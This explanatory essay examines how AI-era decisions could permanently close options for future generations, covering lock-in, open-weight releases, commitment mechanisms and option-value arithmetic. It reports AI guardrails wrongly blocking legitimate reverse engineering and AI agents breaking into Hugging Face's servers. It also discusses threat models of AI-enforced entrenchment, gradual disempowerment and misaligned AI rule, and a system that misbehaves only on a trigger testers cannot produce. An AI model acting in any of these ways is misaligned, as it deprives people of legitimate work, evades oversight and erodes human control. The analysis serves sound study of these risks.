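# Preserving options for future generations in AI development: what institutional commitments can and cannot secure

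## What does it mean to keep options open for future generations?

Preserving options for future generations means leaving them able to decide important matters for themselves, including matters on which people alive today hold firm views. The aim has entered debates about artificial intelligence because companies and governments are making choices that their successors may find hard to reverse, such as whether to publish a powerful model, who should own the companies that train such models, and which decisions to hand over to machines. Some writers also expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do, to make institutions far more durable than any in history. People who want to keep options open usually propose commitments, such as a company's promise to hold back, a law, or a treaty between states.

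In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill compared society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which may then set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical post on the blog Crooked Timber, identifies three claims behind his argument that it considers contentious: society is fairly plastic now, people can shape the values of the future, and history shows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". Someone who doubts the third claim can still care about keeping options open, because a single decision can be irreversible even in a society that otherwise remains open to change.

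### Three ways to lose an option

An option is a course of action that later people will still be able to take if they choose to. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), an analysis of how AGI could make institutions last, mentions that Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns for a while, then re-equipped after a US fleet arrived in 1853. Japan still had the option of having guns during the period when it suppressed them.

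People can lose an option in three ways:

- **It becomes physically impossible.** Human extinction is the plainest case, because nobody remains to choose anything.
- **It becomes too expensive.** A government that lets AI run its benefits system and dismisses the staff could in principle hire and train new people, but the bill grows every year. Expense comes in degrees, and it can fall again.
- **Those in power will never choose it.** A ruler could restore elections tomorrow and never will. Nothing physical stands in the way, yet for everybody else the option has gone.

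When those in power refuse to make a change, we have to ask who had the option to make it. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) describes lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues decline to use that definition because applying it requires saying which beings count and what each of them is able to do, which becomes unclear once people can build beings that dislike certain changes. If engineers designed AI officials with the legal power to repeal a law and a built-in aversion to repealing it, the officials would have the option in a narrow sense, but the citizens under them would not.

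### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence is the way an early event or choice shapes which outcomes are likely later. Lock-in is a strong form of it. Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out, and a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability afterward.

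The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours, but who still treats things like the weather and the DNA of unborn people as random. Suppose this observer gives ten possible systems of world government a 10% chance each. After a war, the observer gives two of them 48% each and the other eight 4% in total. The war was a lock-in event, even though nobody can yet tell which of the two systems will win.

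Finnveden also gave a simpler definition in an interview quoted in *What is lock in*, a survey of rival definitions. Under this definition, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The war would not meet this definition, since neither system is secure yet. The longer definition is better suited to questions about options because it covers moments when possibilities disappear before anything permanent has replaced them.

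MacAskill calls the longer definition the best he knows of, but in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he explains why he still finds the term "lock-in" awkward. It suggests a state nobody can escape, whereas in many of the cases he most wants to capture, powerful people shape society in a certain way and keep it that way. They could change their minds; "it's just that they won't". The definition also has no sharp boundary, because nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". He therefore treats "persistent path-dependence" as the central concept. It covers effects that could easily not have occurred, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future should be in expectation. A concept that allows for degrees also suits institutions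 better, because most of them close off options only partly and for a few decades.

Lock-in and the loss of options overlap but differ. Finnveden and colleagues concede that their definition of lock-in doesn't distinguish between a rash decision to fix one person's best guess and a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. The thoughtful society still has all of its options, even though few futures are likely. People also sometimes lose an option when this barely changes the odds of different long-run futures.

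Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that MacAskill conflates two different processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids deviation. In the other, competition among many evolving parties in a stable universe gradually selects the "fittest" values, without anyone deciding the outcome. If Hanson is right, a commitment such as a constitution can restrain a would-be ruler but not the competitive process, because no one can agree to it on behalf of all the competitors.

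### An example: publishing a model's weights

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model; whoever has a copy can run and alter the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or let anyone download them. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a free download gives universities, small firms and poorer countries something they could not have made. They can adapt the model to a minority language, or run it on their own machines without sending private data to a supplier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that open weights distribute power and reduce single points of failure. In 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, used open-weight models to help investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's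 agents. It did so because guardrails on closed models had wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall the model, meaning withdraw it or repair it everywhere at once. A company that serves a closed model can fix a fault centrally or switch the model off. After publication, the developer cannot rescind access, as the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out, and people who have the weights can pass them on even if hosting sites delete them. Deletion deters many casual misusers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but a motivated one can still find a copy. Finding every copy is physically possible but would cost more than any government could pay, so it is impossible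 in practice.

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight release for more safety testing, and its research head Aidan Clark wrote that "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the models that August, acknowledged that attackers could retrain them for harm and that OpenAI would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. To test this risk before release, OpenAI staff retrained the larger model for biological, chemical and cyber misuse, and concluded that even the altered version stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold. They also found that existing open models came close to the altered version on most of the biological tests, so the release added little to what was already available. However,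 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large one.

Some people see a benefit in models that can't be recalled. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, presents open models as a protection against governments that might interfere with access to information. A later generation living under censorship may be glad that nobody can switch the models off. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open weights, arguing that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that openness seemed at least as likely to have the opposite effect on safeguards, CBS News reports.

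A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but this keeps both options open only for that model and only for a while. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capability. A company that withholds its weights can therefore still recall its own model, but the same capability may soon be circulating in someone else's. The weights could also be stolen, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025.

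### Fixed rules that keep other things open

To keep the option of recalling a model, someone has to make and keep a rule against publishing it. That rule denies universities and small firms what they would have gained from publication. More generally, keeping options open requires fixing some rules, and every fixed rule removes an option. For example, a guarantee of regular elections removes the option of abolishing them.

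Finnveden and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it would be safer to fix nothing. If a society has some fixed chance each year of falling into a state it cannot leave, then over a long enough time it will almost certainly do so. With a yearly chance *p*, the probability that it is still open after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, that probability is about 37% after a thousand years and less than 0.01% after ten thousand. Staying open therefore requires a kind of stability, because the society has to push *p* down towards zero and keep it there.

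Finnveden and colleagues propose an institution that is stable in the face of everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The proposal is attractive, but the difficulty then lies in choosing the approved sources, which somebody alive today would have to do. A generation that accepted slavery would have chosen different ones from ours. Finnveden and colleagues also note that building such an institution might require some of the same procedures as locking in a particular set of values. An outsider could have trouble telling the two projects apart while they were under way.

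Waiting can also close options. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that the start of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progress feeds on itself, may be the last time when nobody knows who will come out ahead. While that is unknown, parties can agree on terms that benefit them all. Once the winners are known, bargaining power sets the terms, and the chance for a fairer deal is gone. The article therefore supports making binding deals early, but with limits: proof that the parties understood the deal, caps on how much of the future anyone can stake, and ways to void a deal that was clearly misconceived from the start.

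### The ladder of commitments, and three questions to ask of each

A commitment can take the form of a public pledge, a company charter, an ownership structure, a statute, a constitution, a treaty or technical enforcement. This list runs roughly from verbal promises to technical mechanisms, but not in strict order of strength. A well-designed ownership structure may outlast a poorly designed statute, and a state may find it easier to leave a treaty than to amend its constitution. A commitment's value depends on who can undo it, how hard that would be, and who would enforce it.

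| Commitment | Who can undo it | At what price | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Whoever made it | Bad publicity | Nobody with legal power |
| Company charter | Directors and shareholders, by the required vote | Legal work, perhaps a dispute | Shareholders, sometimes a public official, through the courts |
| Ownership structure | Whoever holds the controlling rights, sometimes with official consent | Negotiation, possibly a lawsuit | The controlling owner, sometimes a public official |
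| Statute | A later legislature, usually by simple majority | Political effort | Regulators and courts |
| Constitution | Usually a supermajority, often in several bodies | Years of political work | Courts |
| Treaty | A member state that withdraws | Lost trust, possible retaliation | The other member states |
| Technical enforcement | In the ideal case nobody, until the term ends | Breaking or replacing the equipment | The equipment, and whoever inspects it |

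Companies vary widely in how they act on voluntary commitments, the weakest kind. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises that the White House announced in 2023. On one of the eight, scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explains why a low score has so little consequence for a company. No institution can force a laboratory to change, delay or withdraw a product over a voluntary promise, and rivals that spend less on safety gain an advantage. The paper rates the voluntary commitments as failing on four of six measures of legitimate oversight, and the European Union's AI Act as failing on none, though strained on three.

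Most work on the strongest commitments is still at the proposal stage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes computing equipment that would let an owner commit to a set of rules for a fixed period, during which even the owner could not revoke them. The equipment would also prove to other parties that the commitment existed. To avoid a gap between terms, each party could promise to renew some time before expiry, so that a failure to renew would warn the others.

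The three questions draw on a distinction from *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which examines how the United States could convince other states, including its rivals, that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A commitment is credible if the other side believes it. A promiser can earn that belief by ensuring that it would be worse off if it broke its word, or by taking a step that makes breaking it very difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee.

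A penalty deters a promiser from breaking its word only while it exceeds what the promiser would gain, and AI could change whether it does. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A sum that looks enormous today may look trivial after massive economic growth, and a country that has pulled far ahead of its rivals has less reason to fear them. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to deter the promiser in its future position, which nobody can yet measure.

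Sincerity is not enough either, because of what they call the type-shift problem: officials leave, and those who stay may want different things as power comes within reach. Any answer to "Who can undo it?" therefore has to include future officials.

Enforcement requires someone both able and willing to act. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the country. The problem is worse for commitments to future generations, because people who have not been born cannot complain or retaliate as a foreign adversary can. Enforcement therefore falls to someone alive now, who has interests of their own.

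## How could decisions about AI close options for good?

Until now, people have enforced every commitment, and people retire, die and change their minds. This has kept many options from closing permanently, because a ruler who refuses to hold elections will eventually have a successor who might. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would remove this limit, so that an institution could pursue almost any goal for millions of years and perhaps for trillions. Their argument has three steps:

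1. People could store a detailed statement of their goals without losing any of it.
2. They could build AGI systems that pursue those goals competently and go on doing so.
3. If the resulting institution began with enough power, it could fend off whatever might disrupt it.

The argument assumes only AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, not superintelligence.

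### Storing a goal without losing any of it

Writing preserves people's words but not their judgment. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. An AGI could preserve that judgment, according to Finnveden and colleagues, by discussing difficult cases at length with an institution's founders and then answering questions on their behalf after they died. If engineers learned to run a copy of a human brain as software, they could preserve a founder's judgment more directly.

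Either kind of mind would be a computer file, made up of bits that are each 0 or 1. Hardware faults occasionally flip a bit, and digital error correction repairs the damage. The simplest method is to keep several copies and take a majority vote. Suppose that a bit has a 1% chance of flipping in a given year, independently in each copy. With three copies, the vote goes wrong only if at least two of them flip:

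3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000, and with seven to about 1 in 3 million. After each yearly vote the computer overwrites the outvoted copies, so faults don't accumulate. At this rate, a million-bit text stored in 21 copies would have only about a 1 in 30,000 chance of picking up even one error in a million years. Real hardware is far more reliable, and engineers have more efficient methods than plain copying.

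The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would have to spread its copies around the world and replace any that are lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy the file. This step rests on established mathematics, but it only shows that the file would survive, not that the systems reading it would keep obeying it.

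### A constitution with an AGI to enforce it

MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes how the steps might fit together. He imagines that after the arrival of AGI a single country, company or alliance dominates the world militarily and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It could do four things:

1. Align an AGI to the constitution, which means building it so that it understands the text and has enforcing it as its goal.
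2. Give the AGI the power to enforce it. The AGI could run the country itself. Alternatively, all military and police robots could obey the constitution, refer disputes to the AGI and stop anyone from building robots that don't.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights in many places.
4. Reload the original AGI from time to time, so that it can check whether the working systems have kept their goals as they learn.

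The fourth step would prevent later generations from changing what a constitution means in practice by reinterpreting its words, as judges have often done. MacAskill compares consulting the reloaded AGI to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, two of the American founders, and asking them directly. Unless its own founders had told the AGI to accept new interpretations, it would always give their answer.

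Nobody living under a constitution enforced by AI could undo it without defeating the whole army and police. If the alignment had worked, the AI would not die, retire or develop interests of its own. This would close options for good, but it could be used for very different ends. A dictator could use it to make his orders permanent, and a democracy could use it to make sure that there is always another election. Two states could in principle bind themselves to a treaty in the same way.

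### What ended earlier regimes

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues discuss four reasons past governments failed to last and whether each would still apply after AGI.

Foreign rivals are the most obvious threat to a regime's survival. Military defeat ended Nazi Germany, and Spanish invaders and their native allies ended the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. Outsiders can also undermine a regime by living better. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. AGI alone wouldn't remove foreign rivals. That would take a world government, or one power so dominant that the others no longer mattered.

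Evidence is mixed on how much ageing and death limit dictatorships. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. However, Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age, in an analysis that was unpublished when Finnveden and colleagues cited it. Both could be right, because most dictators may fall for other reasons well before old age, while the few regimes that outlast their founders change because the founders die. In that case, ending ageing would most help regimes that are already secure.

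New technologies have also changed which values prosper. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end if no major inventions were left to make. It could stop mattering sooner if one coalition became so strong that no invention could help a weaker group overtake it.

AGI might make the greatest difference to the risk of rebellion. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police officers and clerks, and many coups succeeded because these people joined in or stood aside. A ruler with loyal AI systems in all these jobs would no longer need these people's consent. The population could still revolt, but Finnveden and colleagues think surveillance could prevent this at an affordable cost. They estimate that in 2022, renting computing power similar to or greater than that of a human brain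 cost about $10 an hour. At that price, an AI to watch one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and two decades at the slowest rate would cut this to about $2,400 a year. They also suspect that far less surveillance would be enough.

A single state could replace its human soldiers and officials with AI without first ending ageing or conquering the world. This may be the change that people living there should worry about most, because it would take away their power to refuse.

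### Longer lives, designed people and the first claims in space

MacAskill describes several other ways people alive during the transition to AGI could shape the distant future, the simplest of which is to survive into it. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AGI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

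People might also pass on their values by designing their successors. MacAskill expects most new beings to be AI systems whose makers will choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely supports him, so he would not need to spy on it. The same technology could also close options in a democracy. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If it does, well-meaning parents who made sure their children shared their morals could halt moral progress without intending to.

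Individuals could also make their own beliefs and preferences permanent. A religious believer might choose to become incapable of doubt, or a party loyalist might adopt a permanent preference for the party. Social pressure could spread the practice well beyond fanatics. Some people would then have no motive to reverse the change, such as a person who wants to obey a teacher and wants to keep wanting to. This matters most for people who will hold power for a very long time.

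If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, which nobody can yet know, their first owners could keep them indefinitely, apart from trades and gifts. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. MacAskill calculates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. The division of star systems could therefore happen surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion.

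Concentrated power makes the other routes more dangerous. A world dictator could still choose to reflect or give up power, but MacAskill thinks this unlikely because a dictator doesn't have to justify anything to opponents or even meet them. He also thinks the people most likely to become world dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic.

### How temporary control could become permanent

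Rulers could entrench themselves in stages, even if they initially lacked the means to stay in power forever. MacAskill imagines a world government that is very likely to last ten years. It uses that time to become very likely to last another twenty, then uses the twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such stages would take it past ten thousand years. But if each stage had a 90% chance of success, the government would have only about a 35% chance of completing all ten. Staying in power indefinitely requires a risk of failure that keeps shrinking, as does keeping options open indefinitely.

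The early stages of closing options for good could look quite reasonable. An intelligence explosion might make biological weapons widely accessible. Mass surveillance would help stop people from using them, but it would also help the government running it stay in power.

Governments might have to make such decisions quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while human thought and institutions would speed up much less. If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the government would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

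MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of the fall to come from things other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. If the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 100², or 2,500. If events this century shift the odds to roughly 79 to 21 either way, the variance drops to about 1,660, leaving about two-thirds of it in 2100.

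A more alarming possibility would also reduce the expected variance by a third: a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything, and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing. Someone planning for that possibility would try to avert a single disaster rather than worry about many moderate influences, but the estimate doesn't show which to prepare for. MacAskill offers the estimate as his own view and doesn't derive it from a model.

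### Losing influence without a takeover

In the examples so far, someone chose to fix something in place, even if it was only a parent choosing a child's values. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people could also lose control of their society through "gradual disempowerment", without anyone trying to seize control and without any sudden jump in AI capabilities.

Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to run them. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and reasonably content. As AI becomes cheaper and better at more jobs, employers have a good reason to replace staff, and those that refuse may lose out to competitors. The government then comes to depend on taxes from AI companies. AI systems draft its laws, run its offices, and produce much of what citizens read and watch,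 which influences what they want. Citizens might still vote, but with less and less effect on what the government does.

In this scenario, options disappear mostly because they become too expensive, as with the automated benefits system, but this happens across a whole society at once. If the systems in charge had also stopped responding to people, nothing would make them help people take the work back.

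Some critics doubt that this would happen without a more familiar kind of disaster. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a blog post about the argument, guesses that it is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The post also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. It argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI might serve them better than they serve themselves, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

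This may be right about the quality of the decisions, but people could hand over control for good reasons and still be unable to take it back if they discover a mistake. It also matters whose goals the AI has. A system that faithfully serves a ministry may not serve the citizens the ministry governs.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that scenarios in which AI disempowers people treat them as onlookers. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but neglect feedback that would slow it down, such as political resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. He also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world. The European Union protects workers more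 strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party keeps tighter control over how companies deploy AI.

The British monarchy supports his point about conflict. The government still acts in the name of a king who decides very little, so formal power can outlive real power. But people did notice the change. Parliament fought a civil war against one king and put him to death, and another lost his throne in 1688.

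But resistance doesn't always succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because an employer needs the strikers, and gradual disempowerment would remove this need. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the mechanism, people have the best chance of resisting while others still depend on their work. Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth or worldwide, but a weaker reason to think that people could reverse it at a late stage.

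### Drifting goals, failed alignment and missing hegemons

The AGI-enforced constitution depends on the working systems keeping their goals, which is harder than preserving a file. The systems would have to keep learning about the world, and new experience might change those goals, as it does in humans. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting the systems often, having other systems supervise them, and consulting fresh copies of the original about difficult questions. Many systems with slightly different backgrounds could also vote on a decision.

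A majority vote among AI systems removes drift only if the drift is random. If the same persuasive argument shifts every system's views in the same wrong direction, the majority will be wrong too. A very cautious institution could keep such arguments away from its systems, or even halt progress in philosophy and technology. This would make the systems more stable, but the institution would give up much of what it might have learned.

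Testing can also miss dangerous behaviour. A system could behave well in every situation testers can create, and badly only in one that it can recognise but they can't produce. For example, it might misbehave only when someone shows it the factors of a number too large for the testers to factorise. Supervisors might still detect this by examining the system's internal computations, if researchers learn to interpret them well enough.

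Alignment could also fail from the beginning. Finnveden and colleagues concede that people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people. They believe lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the alignment problem, because human-level systems would be enough and a dominant institution could ban faster or cheaper rivals. But the institution would have to become dominant before it could ban anything, and until then it might have to compete using systems it didn't fully understand. If alignment failed, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI systems would more probably end up ruling the world than leave the future open. Doubts about alignment are therefore a reason to doubt that anyone can lock in the values they choose, but they give little reason to expect that future generations will keep their options.

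The third step in the argument also assumes either that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution, or that one power already has no serious rival. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that a single hegemon will emerge in the decades after AGI, because a small lead could grow very quickly during an intelligence explosion. Without a hegemon, a country could still lock in a constitution at home, but the effect would last only as long as the country kept its share of power.

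Competition might also change values without any ruler choosing it, as Hanson argues. Finnveden and colleagues answer that aligned AI systems could be equally good at gathering resources whatever their final goals, in which case no set of values would have a competitive advantage. This seems too optimistic for values that require giving up power or resources. A society that refuses to use certain weapons, or leaves half its land to nature, may fall behind one that doesn't.

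A more general objection is that civilisation has always been in flux, so there is little reason to think it will settle down now. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and still ends up in one slot. The comparison shows that a settled future is compatible with past flux, but it gives no reason to expect one. His reason for expecting one is that the causes of past change will end: people will live longer, inventions will run out and one power may dominate. But on his own account, new technologies would arrive faster than ever during an intelligence explosion, so one of those causes would grow stronger before it disappeared.

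### Feasible is not the same as likely

Finnveden and colleagues mostly argue that lasting institutions are feasible, and make few claims about whether people will build them. They consider their arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid, and their argument about alignment and drift less certain. They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, since it could stop developing. Leaving alien civilisations aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. Nobody has built even a small version of such an institution, so apart from the mathematics of error correction, these are judgments about technology that doesn't exist yet.

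They also acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution they could never change. MacAskill is more willing to predict that someone will try to create one, noting that rulers have often tried to make their beliefs permanent. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. Such cases are good evidence that rulers will want to make their beliefs permanent, but much weaker evidence that any will be able to, since most attempts to fix a society's beliefs for good have failed.

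People who value democracy, as well as tyrants, could try to lock in their own system, because they may think it reckless to leave a future fascist movement any chance of winning. MacAskill thinks it possible that the American founders have already done something like this. Their constitution has helped to preserve liberal values, in modified form, for more than two centuries. If the United States were the first to build superintelligence, and then based AGI-enforced institutions on the same ideas, a constitution written in 1787 would have shaped the very long-run future.

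## When is keeping an option open worth what it costs?

If some decisions about AI can permanently close options, that is an obvious reason to delay them. But during the delay, people go without the benefits the decision would have brought, and some die before those benefits arrive. Economists began studying this trade-off in the 1970s, looking at decisions about land.

### Why waiting can have value

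Suppose a government can either preserve a tract of wilderness or irreversibly develop it. The government doesn't yet know how much people will value the wilderness, but it will know in ten years. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that preservation is undervalued by the method analysts had been using, which was to estimate the average benefit of each choice and pick the higher. The method undervalues preservation because a government that preserves the land can still decide to develop it in ten years.

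Let P be the later benefit of preserving the land and D the later benefit of developing it, both uncertain today. In the version given by Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, the value of being able to wait is:

option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

E is the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes. E[max(P, D)] is what the government gets on average if it learns the facts before choosing, and max(E[P], E[D]) is what it gets on average if it has to pick the option with the higher average before learning them. Option value can't be negative, because a government that has the facts can always make the choice it would have made without them. The government also doesn't need to dislike risk for option value to matter.

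Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) applies similar reasoning to companies. A firm that builds a factory can't get its money back if the price of its product falls next year. Even if the factory looks profitable on average, the firm may do better to wait a year and build only if the price rises. Dixit and Pindyck compare the opportunity to build to a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Fisher proves that their formula and the environmental one are equivalent. In both, waiting is worthwhile only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it.

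So waiting has this extra value if the choice is irreversible, its outcome is uncertain and people can learn more before making it. For AI, the last condition may be the least likely to hold. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. People learn a lot about an AI system by building and using it, so a developer who waits without testing anything may know little more at the end.

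Keeping an option open and giving it up can both have irreversible consequences. The OECD notes that investment costs can be as irreversible as lost benefits, as when someone buys a fishing fleet that has no other use. Delay is also irreversible for a patient who dies before treatment arrives.

### An illustrative example

In this invented example, a government is deciding whether to deploy an AI system that nobody could later withdraw. Deployment has a 60% chance of being worth +100 to society and a 40% chance of being worth −100. Deploying now is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 on average.

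If the government waits, society loses 10 from the delay, but the government's successors learn which case holds and deploy the system only if it is good. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. The option value is 40, because an informed choice is worth 60 before subtracting the loss from delay and the best uninformed choice is worth 20. After subtracting that loss, society is 30 better off than with the best uninformed choice.

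The successors might misread the evidence, though. Suppose they judge correctly with probability *r*, whichever case holds. They then deploy a good system with probability *r* and a bad one with probability 1 − *r*, which makes waiting worth:

60*r* − 40(1 − *r*) − 10 = 100*r* − 50

This is better than deploying now only if *r* is above 0.7. Deploying without any evidence is already right 60% of the time, and the successors have to improve on that by enough to make up for what is lost by the delay.

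Restraint might also break before anyone has learned anything, for instance because a rival deploys first. Suppose it holds with probability *s*, and that otherwise somebody deploys the system uninformed. Society then gets 20 but has paid 10 for a useless delay. Waiting is now worth:

*s*(100*r* − 50) + 10(1 − *s*)

At *r* = 0.9 this comes to 10 + 30*s*, so waiting is better if *s* is above one third. Restraint can be worth attempting even if it will probably fail, as long as the successors' judgment is good and little is lost by delaying.

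If the delay costs *c* instead of 10, waiting wins when *s*(100*r* − 60) is greater than *c*. The expression on the left is the option value after allowing for bad judgment and broken restraint. A higher cost of delay soon makes the requirements very demanding:

| Cost of delay (*c*) | *r* needed if restraint is sure to hold | *s* needed if *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Above 0.65 | Above 0.17 |
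| 10 | Above 0.70 | Above 0.33 |
| 20 | Above 0.80 | Above 0.67 |
| 30 | Above 0.90 | Waiting never wins |
| 40 | Waiting never wins | Waiting never wins |

Much of the disagreement about delaying AI is about the size of *c*, *r* and *s*.

### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal for waiting is the "long reflection". Ord's *The Precipice* makes it the second of three stages in a plan for humanity. People would first reduce the risk of destroying themselves to a very low level, then work out what kind of future would be best, and only after that start building it.

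*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill describes the idea. He imagines perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years before committing to any one way of settling the stars, and in another interview he suggests a million years. He wants this delay because thoughtful people have often been confident and badly wrong. Aristotle devoted much of his life to ethics and still defended slavery, and MacAskill thinks we are probably making equally serious mistakes.

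He compares the delay to the time a person might spend thinking before choosing a career. If civilisation could last a billion years, a 10,000-year delay would take up 0.001% of that time. In the example, where a good outcome is worth 100, *c* would be 0.001. Almost any chance of success would then justify waiting, provided *r* was above 0.6.

MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it, even if aligned AI could do in an afternoon the philosophy that would take people millennia. He thinks this would give up the options that the reflection is supposed to protect. He would rather have AI systems supply arguments while people make the judgments, and have any handover happen gradually.

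Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts whether humanity could reach such a period, sustain it, or find the best future through it. Sustaining it looks especially hard, since a society with a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down each year has less than a 0.01% chance of lasting ten thousand years, as calculated in the first section. Waiting is still the better choice in the example at *r* = 0.9, because its option value of about 0.0014 exceeds its cost of 0.001. This odd result is a reason to distrust arithmetic that makes delay almost free, not to be confident in the plan.

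A better reply to Stocker is that reflection could be useful even if it is cut short. MacAskill suggests that if some moral disagreements cannot be resolved, people could compromise by devoting different parts of civilisation to different values. He also mentions things that seem good on nearly any moral view, such as a better understanding of the world and a greater ability to empathise. A society that spent fifty years on these before its restraint failed would still have gained something.

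Postponing questions about values until the reflection would still require people to settle some questions about power before it starts. Deals to share power may have to come before anyone knows who will win, as discussed in the first section. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse also want governments to ensure now that data centres and chip production are spread across democratic countries.

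### What delay costs people who don't exist yet

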